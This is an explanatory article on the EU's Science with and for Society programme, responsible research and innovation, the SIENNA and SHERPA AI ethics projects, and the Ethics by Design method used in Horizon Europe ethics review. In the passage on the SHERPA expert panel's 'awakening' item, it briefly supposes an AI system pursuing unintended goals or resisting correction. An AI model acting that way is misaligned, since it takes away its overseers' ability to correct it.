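# The EU's Science with and for Society programme and responsible research and innovation for AI

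## What the programme was and what responsible research and innovation means

Science with and for Society (SwafS) was the part of Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014–2020, that funded work on the relationship between science and the public. Its grants supported areas including science education, gender equality plans for universities, citizen science and research ethics. It also funded two large projects on the ethics of artificial intelligence, SHERPA and SIENNA. The programme ended with Horizon 2020 and has no separate successor.

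The programme's guiding idea was responsible research and innovation (RRI), the idea that researchers, innovators and the public should shape research together so that its course and results fit society's values and needs. People never agreed on one version of RRI. An official at the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the definition that most authors quote. Academics worked with four "dimensions", while the Commission used a list of five or six themes called "keys", so a project could do well on the keys but badly on the dimensions.

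### From a budget to a grant

The EU funds research through multi-year framework programmes; Horizon 2020 was the eighth. First the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, pass a regulation that fixes the total budget and splits it between broad headings. A second law, the specific programme, sets out the objectives under each heading. The Commission then writes work programmes for two or three years at a time. These contain calls for proposals, with budgets and deadlines, and each call is divided into topics, which describe a problem and the results the Commission wants. Universities, companies and other bodies form consortia and apply under a topic. Outside experts score the applications, and the best ones get grants. A subject with no heading in the regulation has no calls of its own, so its supporters depend on the people who draft the other calls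 to include it.

*Regulation (EU) No 1291/2013* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2013) set Horizon 2020's budget at €77.0 billion and capped the SwafS heading at €462.2 million, or 0.6% of the total. "Societal challenges", the heading for fields such as health and energy, got €29.7 billion. The decision on the specific programme (European Union, 2013) gave SwafS its own Part.

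SwafS had a single call for its last three years, 2018 to 2020. The European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 16. Science with and for Society* (2019) lists topics ranging from science education outside the classroom to the ethics of organoids (laboratory-grown tissue that resembles an organ). The call had a little over €63 million a year, according to *Science with and for Society* (2019), a factsheet from the UK Research Office (UKRO) in Brussels. Most topics funded coordination and support actions, which pay for activities such as networks, training and the spread of good practice, and only a few funded research itself.

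The regulation also listed RRI as one of fifteen cross-cutting issues, which every part of Horizon 2020 was meant to take up. A consortium building medical software with health funding would therefore encounter RRI even if it did not apply to SwafS.

### Where the idea came from

The funding line behind SwafS goes back to the food scares and technology disputes of the 1990s over BSE ("mad cow disease"), dioxin in chicken and genetically modified crops. Before then, according to *From Deliberation to Production* (Macq, Tancoigne and Strasser, 2020), the Commission treated public doubt about science mainly as a lack of education. Afterwards, officials began to describe the problem as distrust and to propose public participation as the remedy.

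They had several motives. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, list wanting to secure acceptance of new technologies to keep Europe competitive, wanting critical reflection at an early stage, and believing that involving citizens was right in a democracy. The first motive persisted in the Horizon 2020 regulation, in which the European Parliament and Council of the European Union wanted public outreach alongside citizen engagement, "to generate and sustain public support for Horizon 2020".

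The Fifth Framework Programme (1998–2002) had a strand on the ethical, legal and social aspects of research. The next two each had a dedicated programme, called Science and Society in the Sixth (2002–2006) and Science in Society in the Seventh (2007–2013). Griessler, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation*, put their budgets at €88 million and €280 million, while Macq and colleagues give €330 million for the Seventh. If the €330 million figure is right, the share of the research budget that went to science and society fell from 0.65% to 0.6% when SwafS began. If the €280 million figure is right, the share rose from about 0.55%.

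By 2010 the staff running these programmes were in trouble. A new director-general, Robert-Jan Smits, reorganised the Commission's research department, closed the Science and Society directorate and cut the policy staff working on the subject from 140 to 40. The Commission then left the programme out of its proposal for Horizon 2020. Macq and colleagues, who interviewed nine former heads of unit and policy officers, describe the RRI label as part of a "survival strategy". One official told them that the staff coined the phrase at a day-long brainstorming meeting, while looking for ways to make their earlier work politically relevant. The same official recalled a workshop, some time between autumn 2010 and spring 2011, at which the staff tried to win over members of the European Parliament. Parliament later amended the proposal to restore the programme under the name Science with and for Society,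 though only that official's account links the amendments to the workshop.

On 16 May 2011 the research department brought delegates, most of them academics and science policy officials, to Brussels for a two-day workshop on RRI. Owen and colleagues recall that few if any of them had heard of RRI. The director who opened the meeting asked them to help define the term, which had no agreed meaning yet.

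### Von Schomberg's definition

The definition of RRI that lasted came from René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the department's staff. It appeared in *Towards responsible research and innovation in the information and communication technologies*, a collection that drew on ten Science in Society projects. Von Schomberg (2011) called RRI "a transparent, interactive process" in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", considering the "(ethical) acceptability, sustainability and societal desirability" of the innovation process and the products that reach the market. He said the purpose was to give scientific and technical advances a proper place in society.

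The Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti (2011) published notes that May on a keynote he gave. They have "mutually responsible" where the later text has "responsive". The note-taker may have made a slip, but the distinction is useful. A company can accept responsibility for a product without changing it, but to be responsive it has to be ready to change something when other people object.

In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, Von Schomberg (2013) asks companies to look beyond their immediate competitiveness, and campaign groups to consider a technology's potential benefits as well as its dangers. His example of failure is the genetically modified soya that reached the port of Rotterdam in 1996. Monsanto tried to present Europe with an accomplished fact. Greenpeace, which had not treated such crops as an environmental concern before they came to market, rejected them outright.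 The rules dealt only with safety, so the formal procedure did not consider the wider effects on farming, society and the environment.

He ties the three tests to EU law, so their contents are fairly definite. He doubts that a modern society could agree on a theory of the good life, but the EU's members have at least signed the treaties.

- An innovation is ethically acceptable if it respects the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to privacy, and meets the EU's level of safety protection.
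- It is sustainable if it contributes to sustainable development, in the economic, social and environmental senses together.
- It is socially desirable if it serves aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men.

The test of desirability departs most from ordinary practice. Before a product goes on sale, the state requires its maker to show that it is safe, works and is of adequate quality. No comparable procedure assesses whether the product does any good, and that is left to the market. Von Schomberg wants publicly funded research to be judged by more than sales. But the treaty's aims conflict. They include both a "highly competitive social market economy" and environmental protection, and the definition has no rule for ranking them, so the parties have to argue it out case by case. He would probably accept this, since such argument is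 much of what he means by an interactive process.

### The four dimensions

Academics were developing a parallel version, often called "responsible innovation". Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible research and innovation*, trace part of the interest to the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

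Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published their framework in 2013. They understand responsible innovation as care for the future by way of "collective stewardship of science and innovation", and they ask for four things:

- Anticipation: researchers ask "what if?" about the effects of their work, including the ones they do not intend, while the design is still open.
- Inclusion: they bring in people from outside the laboratory, early enough for those people to have some influence.
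- Reflexivity: they examine their own assumptions and motives, including why they chose to see the problem as they do.
- Responsiveness: they change direction, or stop, in the light of what they have learned.

Responsiveness is the most important part of the framework, because without it the other parts only produce reports. The framework also had influence outside universities. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted it as policy a year after it was published.

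### The keys

In November 2014, the Commission sponsored a conference in Rome, under the Italian presidency of the Council, where participants issued the Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation. They described RRI as a continuing effort to align research with society's "values, needs and expectations", and called on European institutions, member states and research funders to build it into their work. UKRO attributes the declaration to the Council of the EU, but Owen et al. and Griessler et al. both describe it as a conference document. The Council made its own statement on RRI a couple of weeks later.

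A footnote to the declaration listed six keys. For five of them, the European Commission later gave examples of what an organisation might do:

- public engagement: regular ways of involving citizens and civil society groups, for instance in setting research agendas;
- gender equality: gender equality plans;
- science education: new curricula or teaching methods;
- open access: new rules or practices on access to publications and data;
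- ethics: codes of conduct, ethics reviews and rules on research ethics.

The sixth theme was governance, the arrangements that would hold the others together. By the 2018–2020 work programme it was no longer on the list of RRI dimensions. Owen and colleagues write that it seemed too hard to implement, while Griessler and colleagues write that it merged with ethics. Both cite the same 2016 article by Arie Rip, who had chaired the programme's advisory group. The two explanations are compatible, since officials who could not turn governance into calls for proposals may well have placed it under ethics. Governance remained one of the activities that SwafS could fund.

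The list is hard to derive from von Schomberg's definition or from the four dimensions, which have very little to do with science lessons or free access to journals. "Academics scratched their heads", Owen and colleagues write. The explanation is administrative, since the keys were the action lines of the old Science in Society programme, which existed before anyone there spoke of RRI. Macq and colleagues likewise find that the six keys match the subjects of the earlier units almost perfectly. Keeping them gave continuity to the programme and its staff. The Commission had also considered four policy options in 2013, from business as usual to a legally binding initiative, and chose the second mildest, "improved business as usual".

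### An invented example: a triage tool

Suppose a university, a software firm and two hospitals win a Horizon 2020 grant to build an AI triage tool for emergency departments. The tool reads the nurse's notes and measurements such as pulse and temperature, and ranks the people in the waiting room by urgency.

The consortium begins with the keys. For public engagement, it holds two open evenings and asks a patient panel to comment on the screens. Half of the team leaders are women, and the engineers report error rates for women and men separately. A doctoral student teaches a class on machine learning at a local school. The papers are free to read, and the team deposits anonymised data. A research ethics committee approves the study, and a lawyer checks the handling of patient records. An advisory board covers governance, if the Commission still wants it. Some of this is useful. The separate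 error rates, for example, might expose a tool that overlooks heart attacks in women. But nobody has had to ask whether the emergency department needs a ranking.

Applying the four dimensions means the team has to start at an earlier stage. Anticipation means asking what happens after six months, when nurses have stopped questioning the ranking, or when a manager sees the tool as a reason to employ fewer of them. Inclusion means talking to nurses and patients before writing any code. The nurses explain that patients get worse while they wait and nobody checks on them again, and that the first ranking is rarely the problem. Reflexivity means asking why the team chose ranking at all. The main reason is that the hospitals had years of triage records to train on, and those records contain the nurses' past mistakes as well as their skill. Responsiveness means acting on what the team has learned.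 It could build a tool that prompts a nurse to check again on anyone who has waited too long, or it could conclude that the hospitals need another nurse more than they need software and return the rest of the grant.

The four dimensions set no minimum standard that would make a consortium return its grant, and few would do so voluntarily. A team can hold the workshops, record the concerns and still build the tool it originally planned. The keys allow more than this consortium did. The European Commission counted agenda setting and foresight as public engagement, and a team that took those seriously could discover the nurses' complaint. But a team can also satisfy the public engagement key with two open evenings, and a busy team often will.

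The Dutch government gave up a national system of electronic patient records in 2011, after some 15 years and €300 million, because the senate rejected it over privacy. Von Schomberg argues that technology drove the project, and that questions about who owned the data and who was responsible for mistakes were left until the system was mature, when they were hard to settle. A defender of the keys could fairly reply that an ethics check is one of them, and that an early and serious one might have caught these problems.

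### The dispute over the keys

Both sides in this dispute wanted RRI to succeed. Griessler and colleagues call them the "high church", mostly academics, and the "low church", mostly officials and research funders. The high church sees the keys as a bureaucratic package. Rip thinks the keys had more to do with preserving a programme and its cross-cutting theme than with any concept of responsibility. Owen and colleagues add that the original aim was to change how Europe directs innovation, and that the keys did not address this.

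The low church answers that the academic version is vague and hard to explain or put into practice. RRI had opponents inside the Commission, and its supporters there needed something that colleagues could grasp at once and connect with policies they already accepted. They also needed something to measure so that they could show results. Owen and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that the keys were practicable, that researchers recognised them, and that gender inequality in science is a real problem whether or not it belongs in a definition of RRI.

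The critics are not neutral, since they include the people who wrote the definition and the four dimensions. Their account of where the keys came from still holds up, because the officials whom Macq and colleagues interviewed tell much the same story. That origin does not make the keys useless, since many sensible policies began as ways to save a department. The stronger complaint is about the effect of measuring the keys. In 2015 an expert group under Roger Strand tried to widen them, adding indicators for social justice and sustainability and proposing mostly qualitative measures. The Commission had asked for specific, measurable indicators, and it later funded a monitoring project, MoRRI, that came closer to providing them. According to Owen and colleagues, the indicators tied RRI still more tightly to the five keys.

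Researchers with SwafS grants often worked with both the Commission's and the academic version of responsible research and innovation. They depended on Commission officials for money, and the officials depended on them for ideas. The researchers therefore organised their formal reports to the Commission around the keys and wrote more freely in their academic papers. Griessler and colleagues call this habit "subversive humanism", a term they borrow from Strand and his colleague Jack Spaapen.

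## How the programme paid for research on AI ethics

SwafS paid for some of its work on AI ethics under the heading of governance. CORDIS, the Commission's online record of the projects it funds, lists SHERPA under two SwafS objectives. One was to develop the governance of RRI and promote an ethics framework for research. The other was to assess environmental, health and safety impacts in advance as a precaution. SHERPA and SIENNA were both coordination and support actions, so their grants paid for studies, consultations and guidelines, and neither consortium had to build an AI system. Work on AI ethics also received money outside SwafS, through RRI work attached to technical research.

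### SIENNA

Under topic SwafS-18-2016, the Commission funded work on the ethics of human genomics, human enhancement (technology that takes human performance beyond its usual range) and "man-machine interactions", according to CORDIS's *The ethics of technologies with high socio-economic impact*. A consortium of eleven core partners and two associates, led by the University of Twente in the Netherlands, won the grant and interpreted "man-machine interactions" as AI and robotics. Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues (2021), in *Sustainability plan*, put the project's budget at €3,996,787.50 for October 2017 to March 2021. This covered all three areas and was a little under 1% of the total SwafS budget.

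The partners followed much the same steps for each technology. For AI and robotics, SIENNA (2018) first reviewed present and future applications and their likely social, economic and environmental effects. The partners then compared laws inside and outside the EU, paying particular attention to human rights, and collected existing ethics codes. Their ethical analysis covered general problems with the technology as well as problems with particular products and fields of use. Philip Brey, the philosopher who coordinated the project, says in CORDIS's *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies* that the team also wanted to map the challenges of the next 20 years.

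SIENNA's main product for genomics was a proposed international code of conduct for sharing data. For human enhancement, it was a set of ethics guidelines, which Brey says were the first. For AI, SIENNA produced a strategy for the groups involved and a set of practical tools, including Ethics by Design, a method for turning ethical values into tasks at each stage of building a system.

### What the public told SIENNA

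About €1 million, a quarter of the budget, went on a public opinion survey. In March and April 2019 the polling company Kantar telephoned people in seven EU countries and in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots* (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019) reports about 1,000 interviews in each country, 11,088 in total. The averages below give every country the same weight, whatever its population. "Intelligent machines" means AI and robots together.

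| Question | Average across 11 countries |
|---|---|
| Should robots in workplaces and public places look and behave like humans? | 29% in favour, 52% against |
| Should people be allowed a robot as a romantic partner? | 12% in favour, 72% against |
| Will intelligent machines understand and communicate as well as humans within 20 years? | 63% definitely or probably |
| Will they be able to replace professionals such as doctors and teachers within 20 years? | 53% likely, 45% unlikely |
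| How will wider use at work affect inequality between rich and poor? | 61% more inequality, 11% less |
| How will wider use affect people's control over their decisions and actions? | 55% less control, 13% more, 28% no change |
| What will the overall effect on your country be? | 46% positive, 30% negative, 23% neutral |

The Dutch were the most optimistic, with 61% expecting a positive effect on their country. France had the largest share of negative answers, at 43%.

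These figures are rough. Between 2% and 8% of the people Kantar tried to reach completed an interview, and they may have been more interested in technology than those who declined. In South Korea, 76% of respondents had a degree, compared with 36% of the population. Kantar weighted the answers to correct for education, but it could not correct for interest. Each call also covered all three technologies in about 15 minutes, with a median of 4.2 minutes on AI and robots. In a foreword added in 2020, Brey warned that the results were not meant to answer policy questions.

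The survey figures, including the 46%, are also too old to quote as current. In 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Pew asked a different question in a different set of countries, so comparing the two surveys does not prove that opinion has become more negative.

Kantar also held day-long citizen panels in Paris, Hamburg, Warsaw, Athens and Madrid in April 2019. SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to AI and robotics* (2019) covers the two hours each panel spent on this subject. The 253 participants included at least ten people per city from groups such as immigrants, people over 70 and people with disabilities or mental health conditions. Participants often confused AI with robots, but were fairly comfortable with both. They liked human-looking robots least, and worried about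 robots being used with children and vulnerable people. They struggled to see how a programmer could prepare a self-driving car for every possible collision. Many wanted regulation to protect the public from unintended consequences.

Kantar's moderators had no expertise in the technology, and the discussion of remedies was short. The text warns against basing decisions about regulation on the results, although SIENNA says in its foreword that it hopes policymakers will take the citizens' views into account.

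### SHERPA

De Montfort University in Leicester coordinated SHERPA, which ran from 2018 to 2021 under topic SwafS-22-2017. The project studied "smart information systems", its term for AI combined with big data analytics. Its 11 partners in six European countries included universities, companies, standards bodies and artists.

The team wrote ten case studies of systems already in use, in fields such as insurance, farming, electricity grids and city government, and five scenarios about future ones. SHERPA also planned 45 interviews, an online survey of around 1,000 people and a Delphi study, in which 60 experts would answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the earlier answers before each new round. It later reported that it had completed the 45 interviews but had only a little over 300 survey respondents.

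The Delphi study also fell short. The team invited 231 experts and received 41 usable responses in the first round, 26 in the second and 43 in the third (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020, *Delphi Study Report*).

In the first round, the experts answered open questions. When asked for the most important ethical problems, they most often named lack of transparency (19 mentions), followed by lack of privacy (17) and bias and discrimination (17). In the second round, they scored 39 problems from 1 to 5 for the number of people affected, the seriousness of the effect and the likelihood of public debate, and SHERPA averaged the three scores. Misuse of personal data scored highest (4.05), followed by loss of privacy (3.96), restricted access to information (3.85), bias (3.80) and effects on democracy (3.80). Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring ethics and human rights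 in artificial intelligence* that many of the gaps between items are too small to support a ranking.

The experts also scored 52 possible remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. None of the 18 regulatory measures ranked in the top 15. In the last round, each expert could choose up to three of those 15 for immediate action. Of the 117 choices, 16 went to methods for testing AI systems thoroughly, 13 to frameworks, guidelines and toolkits for developers, and 10 to dialogue with the people affected.

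The experts proposed regulation more often than anything else in the first round, and they gave four regulatory measures, including better enforcement of human rights law, at least 4 for desirability. These measures ranked lower once SHERPA averaged in the experts' lower scores for whether anyone could or would introduce them. The final round offered only the top fifteen options, none of which was a law, so its results do not show that the experts opposed regulation. They did, however, rate a specialist agency for the safety of algorithms among the least desirable regulatory measures, and it scored 3.07 overall.

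### The case for a regulator

SHERPA recommended an EU agency for AI and a stronger EU regulatory framework. Its other proposals included impact assessments, standards for AI ethics, ethics officers inside organisations, and education tailored to different groups. Santiago and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations on regulation depart from the panel's preferences and are based on the project's other research.

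The idea of a regulator predated the consultation. The project's objectives on CORDIS already included terms of reference for one, a document setting out its remit. CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* lists the finished document among SHERPA's results, along with the final recommendations and a review of methods for assessing the impact of AI. SHERPA may well have been right about the agency, but the panel did not support it, so the case for it has to rest on the other research.

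Stahl and colleagues had hoped for a consensus and were surprised not to get one. They suggest that "AI" is too broad a term to organise the debate around, and that the problems are too closely connected to solve one at a time. A rule protecting personal data, for instance, also affects discrimination and the distribution of profits. They conclude that legislation might achieve more by shaping the whole network of companies, users and institutions around AI than by targeting single issues.

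The study's design offers a simpler explanation. A Delphi panel moves towards agreement when people reconsider their answers after seeing what others think. SHERPA asked for something different in each round, so the experts never returned to the same question. At least 17 of the 43 people who answered in the last round had not given a usable answer in the round before. The experts responded anonymously, so the researchers could not track how anyone's views changed.

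### PANELFIT and TechEthos

PANELFIT, which also began in 2018, covered the law and ethics of information and communication technology (ICT) research as a whole, including AI. Its main product was a set of guidelines on data and ICT research. It also worked with policymakers and users to improve EU and national rules. The coordinators of SIENNA, SHERPA and PANELFIT met regularly, and the three projects jointly published an article on future ethical standards for ICT, big data, AI and robotics.

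TechEthos won funding under SwafS-29-2020, for which the Commission had suggested a grant of about €4.00 million. The Commission wanted a consortium to identify three or four further technologies with large social and economic effects and analyse them much as SIENNA had done. The topic mentions AI as an example of a technology with complex ethical problems, but applicants had to complement SIENNA, which had already covered AI. TechEthos was therefore relevant to AI mainly because it extended SIENNA's methods. The main products the Commission asked for were a code of conduct for researchers and guidelines to ensure "ethics by design".

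Much of this money went to a small group of organisations. The University of Twente, the consultancy Trilateral Research and the EUREC Office, which represents a network of research ethics committees, were partners in both SIENNA and SHERPA. Rodrigues and colleagues count SHERPA and TechEthos among the new projects that grew out of SIENNA's partnerships. This overlap helped the teams build on each other's work. It also means that when one project adopted another's results, its own members had often written them.

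### RRI attached to technical research

Before Horizon 2020 began, some Commission officials had decided that the usual studies of ethical, legal and social aspects were inadequate for fields such as AI, robotics and brain simulation, and they wanted responsibility to be part of the technical research itself. The Commission paid for several support projects in ICT. Owen and colleagues name four: one that promoted RRI in ICT generally, one called HubIT, one on ethics and learning in robotics, and one on involving users in large trials of the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that exchange data.

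In their judgement, these were "sister projects" that accompanied the main research consortia, offered them a wider perspective and drew lessons about RRI, but did not create a self-sustaining culture of RRI. Owen and colleagues make the same complaint about RRI more broadly. In a number of cases, they argue, it ran in parallel with the technical work or was only loosely connected to it, and did little to foster lasting institutional change.

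They offer this as a reflection and do not measure it, but it deserves some weight because part of the passage on ICT comes from Robert Madelin, who ran the Commission's digital department and had supported making RRI a cross-cutting issue. He had little reason to play down the results. It also fits what responsiveness requires, because a separate team can hold workshops and think ahead, but only the engineers and their managers can change the design.

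The Human Brain Project, a large European project, brought RRI closer to the research. It developed computing platforms for brain simulation, neuroscience-based robotics and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells. At least one of its grants included an RRI component, which Rodrigues and colleagues describe as promoting best practice in the project's research infrastructure. SIENNA collaborated with the project, and SHERPA published a case study on brain research. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge funding from both the Human Brain Project and SHERPA for their Delphi article. An RRI team inside a consortium can talk to the scientists every week, but if nobody has to act on its findings, it can still become one of the loosely connected elements that Owen and colleagues criticise.

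### Reach and use

The SIENNA team estimates in its final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, that the project reached more than 5 million people, but does not explain how it counted them. The project's channels included social media and newsletters, so "reached" may mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen. The team also describes uptake as good "in our assessment".

In SIENNA's more candid internal review, Rodrigues and colleagues list limited communication of results, late delivery of the main proposals, staff changes, and too few engineers and companies in the consortium. They add that the project plan had put less emphasis on influencing policy. The Commission's decision to use SIENNA's guidelines in its own ethics review is much firmer evidence of influence than the 5 million, because it shows that an organisation outside the consortium changed its procedure.

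In a smaller example, Socitm, a British association for public-sector technology staff, reproduces SHERPA's guidance on accountability in its *Ethical framework for Smart Information Systems* and credits the project. This shows that someone outside the project found the text useful, but not that any council bought or built a different system because of it.

### The risks they studied

The projects focused on harms that AI systems in use around 2020 could do to individuals and society: loss of privacy, discrimination, opaque decisions, unemployment, and damage to democracy. SHERPA also studied cyberattacks and the malicious use of AI.

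Santiago and colleagues noticed gaps in their experts' first answers, which dealt mainly with immediate effects on users in Europe. Only one expert mentioned physical harm, although self-driving cars and autonomous weapons can cause it. Nobody mentioned the environment or the workers who extract the raw materials and make the devices. SHERPA added both subjects to the second round, where the environment scored fairly high and abuses in the supply chain ranked near the bottom. SIENNA's survey had two questions on humanlike robots but none on privacy or discrimination, which SHERPA's experts ranked near the top.

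More advanced AI received little attention in the Delphi study. The nearest item was the "awakening" of AI, which scored 3.01 and came fifth from bottom, although the experts thought it likely to cause public debate. Stahl and colleagues take this as a sign that the topic gets more coverage than it deserves. They connect "awakening" with the idea of an AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate, and note that such ideas are common in science fiction.

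The label "awakening" makes the score hard to interpret because it suggests that a machine becomes conscious, which an expert could reasonably score low. But a system does not have to be conscious to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or to resist correction. An expert who worried about those dangers but thought machine consciousness was a fantasy would have had to choose which of the two to score.

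## Ethics by Design and the ethics review of EU-funded AI research

Ethics by Design is the SHERPA and SIENNA output that EU-funded AI researchers are most likely to encounter. The Commission recommends the method to applicants for Horizon Europe funding but does not require it. Applicants must, however, go through a separate ethics review, in which they answer questions about their AI and outside experts check the answers.

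### How the method works

In 2019 the European Parliament called for every AI model in use to have "ethics by design", but there was no complete procedure for achieving it. SHERPA wrote the first version and called its guidelines "operational", meaning ready for use. However, *Project SHERPA guidelines* says that system developers could perhaps not use them directly and would also need training. SIENNA improved the method and, in *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics*, presented a general version and versions for three common ways of organising technical projects.

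At the Commission's request, Dainow and Brey (2021) then explained the method to applicants in a 28-page guidance note, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. Their reviewers included two people from SHERPA. The published text still contains what look like a reviewer's comments, including a question about whether to add requirements on data trusts.

The method is based on the idea that some design choices have much the same effect wherever people use the product. For example, an app that shares personal information without consent violates privacy no matter who installs it. Designers can make a good result more likely but cannot guarantee one, because people may use a system in ways nobody foresaw. The method therefore sets out what engineers should do and lets them decide how to do it.

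It starts from six values, based mainly on the work of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI:

- Human agency: people keep control of important decisions about their lives, and the system does not deceive or manipulate them.
- Privacy and data governance: the team processes personal data lawfully, and uses no more of it than necessary.
- Fairness: the team avoids bias in the data and the algorithms, and people with different abilities can use the system.
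- Well-being: the system does not harm individuals, society or the environment.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI, what it can do and, where possible, why it reached a decision.
- Accountability and oversight: people can supervise and audit the system, and somebody answers for the results.

A team applies these values in five steps. First, in assessment, it compares the system's purpose with the values and reconsiders the purpose if they conflict. In instantiation, it turns the values into characteristics that this particular system should have. In mapping, it turns those characteristics into actions. For example, fairness might become a formal bias check before anyone uses the data. In application, the team decides where each action belongs in its usual way of working. Finally, in implementation, it carries out the actions, which takes most of the time.

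To help with the last two steps, Dainow and Brey divide development into six phases with 63 tasks.

| Phase | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Check the system's aims against the ethical requirements |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Assess the ethical risks of the complete design plan |
| High-level design | 21 | Plan how the system will record its decisions for human review |
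| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Test imported data for bias |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Check the algorithms for bias |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Try to predict the wider consequences of using the system |

Teams can repeat the phases or change their order. Some tasks will not apply to a given system, and a team may need others not on the list.

### One requirement from specification to testing

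If the consortium with the triage tool adds a chatbot that asks waiting patients about their symptoms, the transparency principle requires that the patients know they are dealing with an AI.

During the specification of requirements, the team compares its plans with this rule. The chatbot needs a way to tell patients what it is, and nothing about it should make them think it is a nurse. If the team planned to call the chatbot "Nurse Anna" and give it a photograph, they can drop the idea now without having to redo any work.

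In high-level design, the designers check whether each planned feature could mislead anyone. Two of the 21 tasks address this directly. One is to design ways of telling people when the system is making decisions about them, and the other is to ensure that people are told if they could mistake any part of it for a human. Dainow and Brey warn that a label may not be enough, because some people do not know what "chatbot" means. The team might therefore plan an opening message in plain words, with a spoken version.

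The engineers build the message during detailed design and development. No task in this phase is specifically about disclosure, but some affect it. The interface has to work for people with different abilities, so a blind patient must be able to hear the message. The team should also record how it met the requirement.

Testing is the most demanding phase, because the team has to find out whether patients understood that they were talking to a machine, and patients may not read a notice that tells them so. Under Ethics by Design, a failure here is as serious as a software bug, and the system is unfinished until the team has fixed it. There is no pass mark, so if 90 patients out of 100 understood, the team must decide for itself whether the other ten are too many.

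Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, now also sets legal transparency requirements for some systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on these requirements on 8 May 2026, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* (2026).

### What Horizon Europe requires

Applicants begin with a table of ethics issues, which covers subjects such as animals and personal data. AI was a new entry in Horizon Europe (Karatzas, 2022, *Horizon Europe ethics general*). Applicants who tick any issue must explain how they will deal with it. They can write up to 5,000 characters in each of two sections and add an annex, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

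Two ethics experts then screen the shortlisted proposals, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). Proposals without ethics issues skip this stage, and those involving human embryos go straight to a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a proposal, clear it on conditions such as hiring an independent ethics adviser, or send it for the fuller assessment. The University of Ljubljana lists AI that involves cooperation between humans and machines as one example of a serious or complex case. Assessors can add obligations to the grant agreement and, after a second assessment, block the funding. The Commission may also carry out checks during the project and, in severe cases, reduce or end the grant.

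Whether the AI is technically robust is a matter for the scientific evaluators, and the ethics experts take their view into account.

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) has five AI questions for Horizon Europe applicants:

- Does the project develop, deploy or use AI?
- Could the AI stigmatise people or discriminate against them?
- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making?
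- Could it have negative social or environmental effects, including through plausible alternative uses?
- Does it raise any other ethical issue, such as covert AI or lifelike robots?

Ethics by Design's creators later described this as a list of nine questions, but four of the guide's nine questions concern weapons and apply only to the European Defence Fund.

Applicants who answer yes must explain more. If the AI influences decisions, they must show how people will keep meaningful control of the most important parts. If it could have negative social or environmental effects, they must justify the need for the technology. If the triage consortium acknowledged that its tool might, for instance, put nurses out of work, it would have to explain why the emergency department needed a ranking.

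SIENNA's influence on these compulsory questions may matter more than the optional method. Its team worked with the Commission on the research ethics framework for AI, and SIENNA's *Sustainability report* lists a contribution to the self-assessment process.

In the same guide, the European Commission introduces Ethics by Design as an approach that "will greatly facilitate your ethics compliance". Dainow and Brey state that it is optional, and that their note is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. Confusingly, they still write "MUST" in capitals throughout. Some of these rules are binding anyway, because they also appear in data protection law or in the Commission's own guide. A consortium can ignore the list of 63 tasks, but it still has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and describe in its proposal how it will do so.

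Later descriptions of the method's status have often been stronger than this. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* recommended that the Commission promote the method through training and guidelines, and separately that it add a requirement for ethical use of AI to the self-assessment. Brey told CORDIS that the Commission "will use" the method in its review and that potentially hundreds of projects would use SIENNA's work. He and Dainow later wrote that the Commission had "adopted" the method as part of the review, and *Ethical theories, governance models, and strategic frameworks for responsible AI adoption and organizational success* (2025) uses the word "incorporated". Both words are defensible, since the Commission does refer applicants to the method, but they could easily lead a reader to conclude that funded AI projects must follow it.

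### A 2021 guide in 2026

The self-assessment guide is older than the AI Act. In spring 2026 the version in use was still 2.0, dated 13 July 2021, according to the University of Ljubljana and the slides *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026). In the guide, the Commission describes the AI Act as pending and encourages applicants to use a voluntary checklist until the law enters into force.

More recent guidance includes the European Commission's *Standard briefing slides for experts* (2025), which the Commission uses to brief evaluators. It revised the slides on AI in May and December 2025. Horizon Europe also co-funds Eurostars, a grant scheme for small companies that has its own guide, Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026). Eureka added information on implementing the AI Act to the guide in June 2025. The Commission has also issued a call, listed by CORDIS in 2025, for bids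 to write new guidance for applicants on research ethics and integrity.

The age of the guidance note on Ethics by Design also causes a practical problem. Many of its tasks are possible only if the team can examine the data behind its model. A university building a hospital chatbot in 2026 would probably start with a company's language model, and could not inspect all of its training data. For bought-in systems, Dainow and Brey advise choosing the product that best meets the requirements and asking the seller for samples of its transparency documents. This is reasonable advice, but a university has little power to make a large AI company provide them.

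### What the AI Act leaves to funders

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

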